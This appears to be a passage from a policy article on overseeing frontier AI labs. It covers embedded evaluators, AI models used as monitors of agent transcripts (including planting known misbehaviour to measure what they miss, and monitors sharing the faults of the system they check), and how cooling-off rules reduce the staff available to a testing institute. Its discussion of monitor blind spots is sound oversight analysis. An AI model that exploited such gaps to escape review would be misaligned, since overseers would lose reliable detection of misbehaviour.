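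Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners at large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. A Federal Reserve team at a large bank had about three times as many people. But six researchers may be enough to investigate a few important questions properly, if they can choose which ones.

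An overseer's legal status matters more than the size of its team. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their questions, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement. METR and Redwood have acknowledged the effect of this dependence. According to Reuters, they told readers of their Hugging Face investigation that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected their judgement about what to write and redact, though they stood by their findings.

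One advantage METR has over a bank examiner is that it can publish its findings. Beim's findings and Segarra's recordings became public only years after the deference they documented, and bank supervision is still largely secret. If METR softened a conclusion about Anthropic, other researchers could at least read the argument and challenge it.

Neither company's embedded evaluators seem to have published results by the end of November. METR published a report on the pace of Anthropic's research that month, but it was from a separate project that began before the September pledge. If Apollo started when OpenAI announced the agreements, its four months will end in mid-March 2027. A regulator could use such teams without employing them if the law let it choose them and read their unredacted reports.

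### Automated tests and the models that run them

Software can do some of the checking. FINRA, a private body that polices US securities firms, uses algorithms to search reports of stock market trades for signs of manipulation. There are too many reports for people to read, but software can process them because they follow a standard format. An AI regulator could similarly run a fixed set of tests on every new version of a model and have a specialist review only the unusual results.

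Transcripts of AI agents are much less orderly, so evaluators use other AI models to read them, as METR and Redwood did with the Hugging Face records. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. A regulator that relied on such results without checking a sample might miss the most important records.

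A regulator that uses an AI to search a developer's records could measure how much the AI misses by hiding known examples of misbehaviour among them. If the regulator planted 20 and the AI found 15, it would know that the AI missed about a quarter of examples like those. It would learn much less about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to plant.

Automation can also make a regulator dependent on the companies in a new way, as METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI when they used its own model to read its records. A developer could raise the price of its model or withdraw it, and a model might miss faults that it shares with the system under investigation. A competitor's model would avoid some of these problems, but the regulator might then have to send one company's confidential records to another's computers.

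An open-weight model on government computers avoids both kinds of dependence, but judging by AISI's cyber tests, it would probably be some months behind the best closed models. For sorting records, a regulator could reasonably accept that lag in exchange for control over its own tools.

### How recusal reduces the number of available staff

All these methods still need some people who understand frontier models, and conflict-of-interest rules limit which cases those people can work on.

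A testing institute has 100 technical staff. Ten came straight from each of three developers, and only these 30 have frontier experience. They work on two-year contracts and arrived at a steady rate, so half of them joined within the past year. Six of the 30, two from each developer, specialize in biological weapons. The institute now has to test a model from Developer A, one of the three developers.

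| Cooling-off rule | All technical staff available | With frontier experience | Frontier biology specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 6 |
| One year, former employer only | 95 | 25 | 5 |
| Two years, former employer only | 90 | 20 | 4 |
| One year, any developer | 85 | 15 | 3 |
| Two years, any developer | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The two-year rule for former employers leaves 90 of the 100 staff available but excludes a third of those with frontier experience, including everyone who has worked inside Developer A. If a proper biology test needs five of the specialists, the institute no longer has enough. Because contracts last two years, someone hired from Developer A could never test its models during her contract.

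The two-year rule that covers every developer does the most to counter loyalty to the industry as a whole. But it also leaves the institute with nobody who has worked on a frontier model, so the 30 recruits would spend their contracts on research or general standards. The rule would make sense only if the institute could offer the recruits longer contracts or find the same experience elsewhere.

Rules that bar staff only from testing a former employer's models do less damage when the institute is testing models from all three developers. Staff from Developer A can test Developer B's model, those from B can test C's, and those from C can test A's, so all 30 have work to do. They might still be biased against a former rival, so someone without industry ties should sign off on the conclusions.

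The shares that staff own can matter more than the length of the cooling-off period. For example, a two-year rule for former employers might leave a regulator with 20 people who can review Developer A. If half of them own shares in Developer B or C, they may have to withdraw too, leaving only ten, because a bad result for A could help its competitors. Requiring recruits to sell their shares before they start would keep all 20 available, if enough of them still took the job.

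A smaller institute would find it harder to staff its work under the same rules. With 30 technical staff and the same proportions, it would have nine people from developers, about two of them with expertise in biological weapons. The two-year rule for former employers would probably leave about one of those two available to work on Developer A's model, and nobody to check that person's work.
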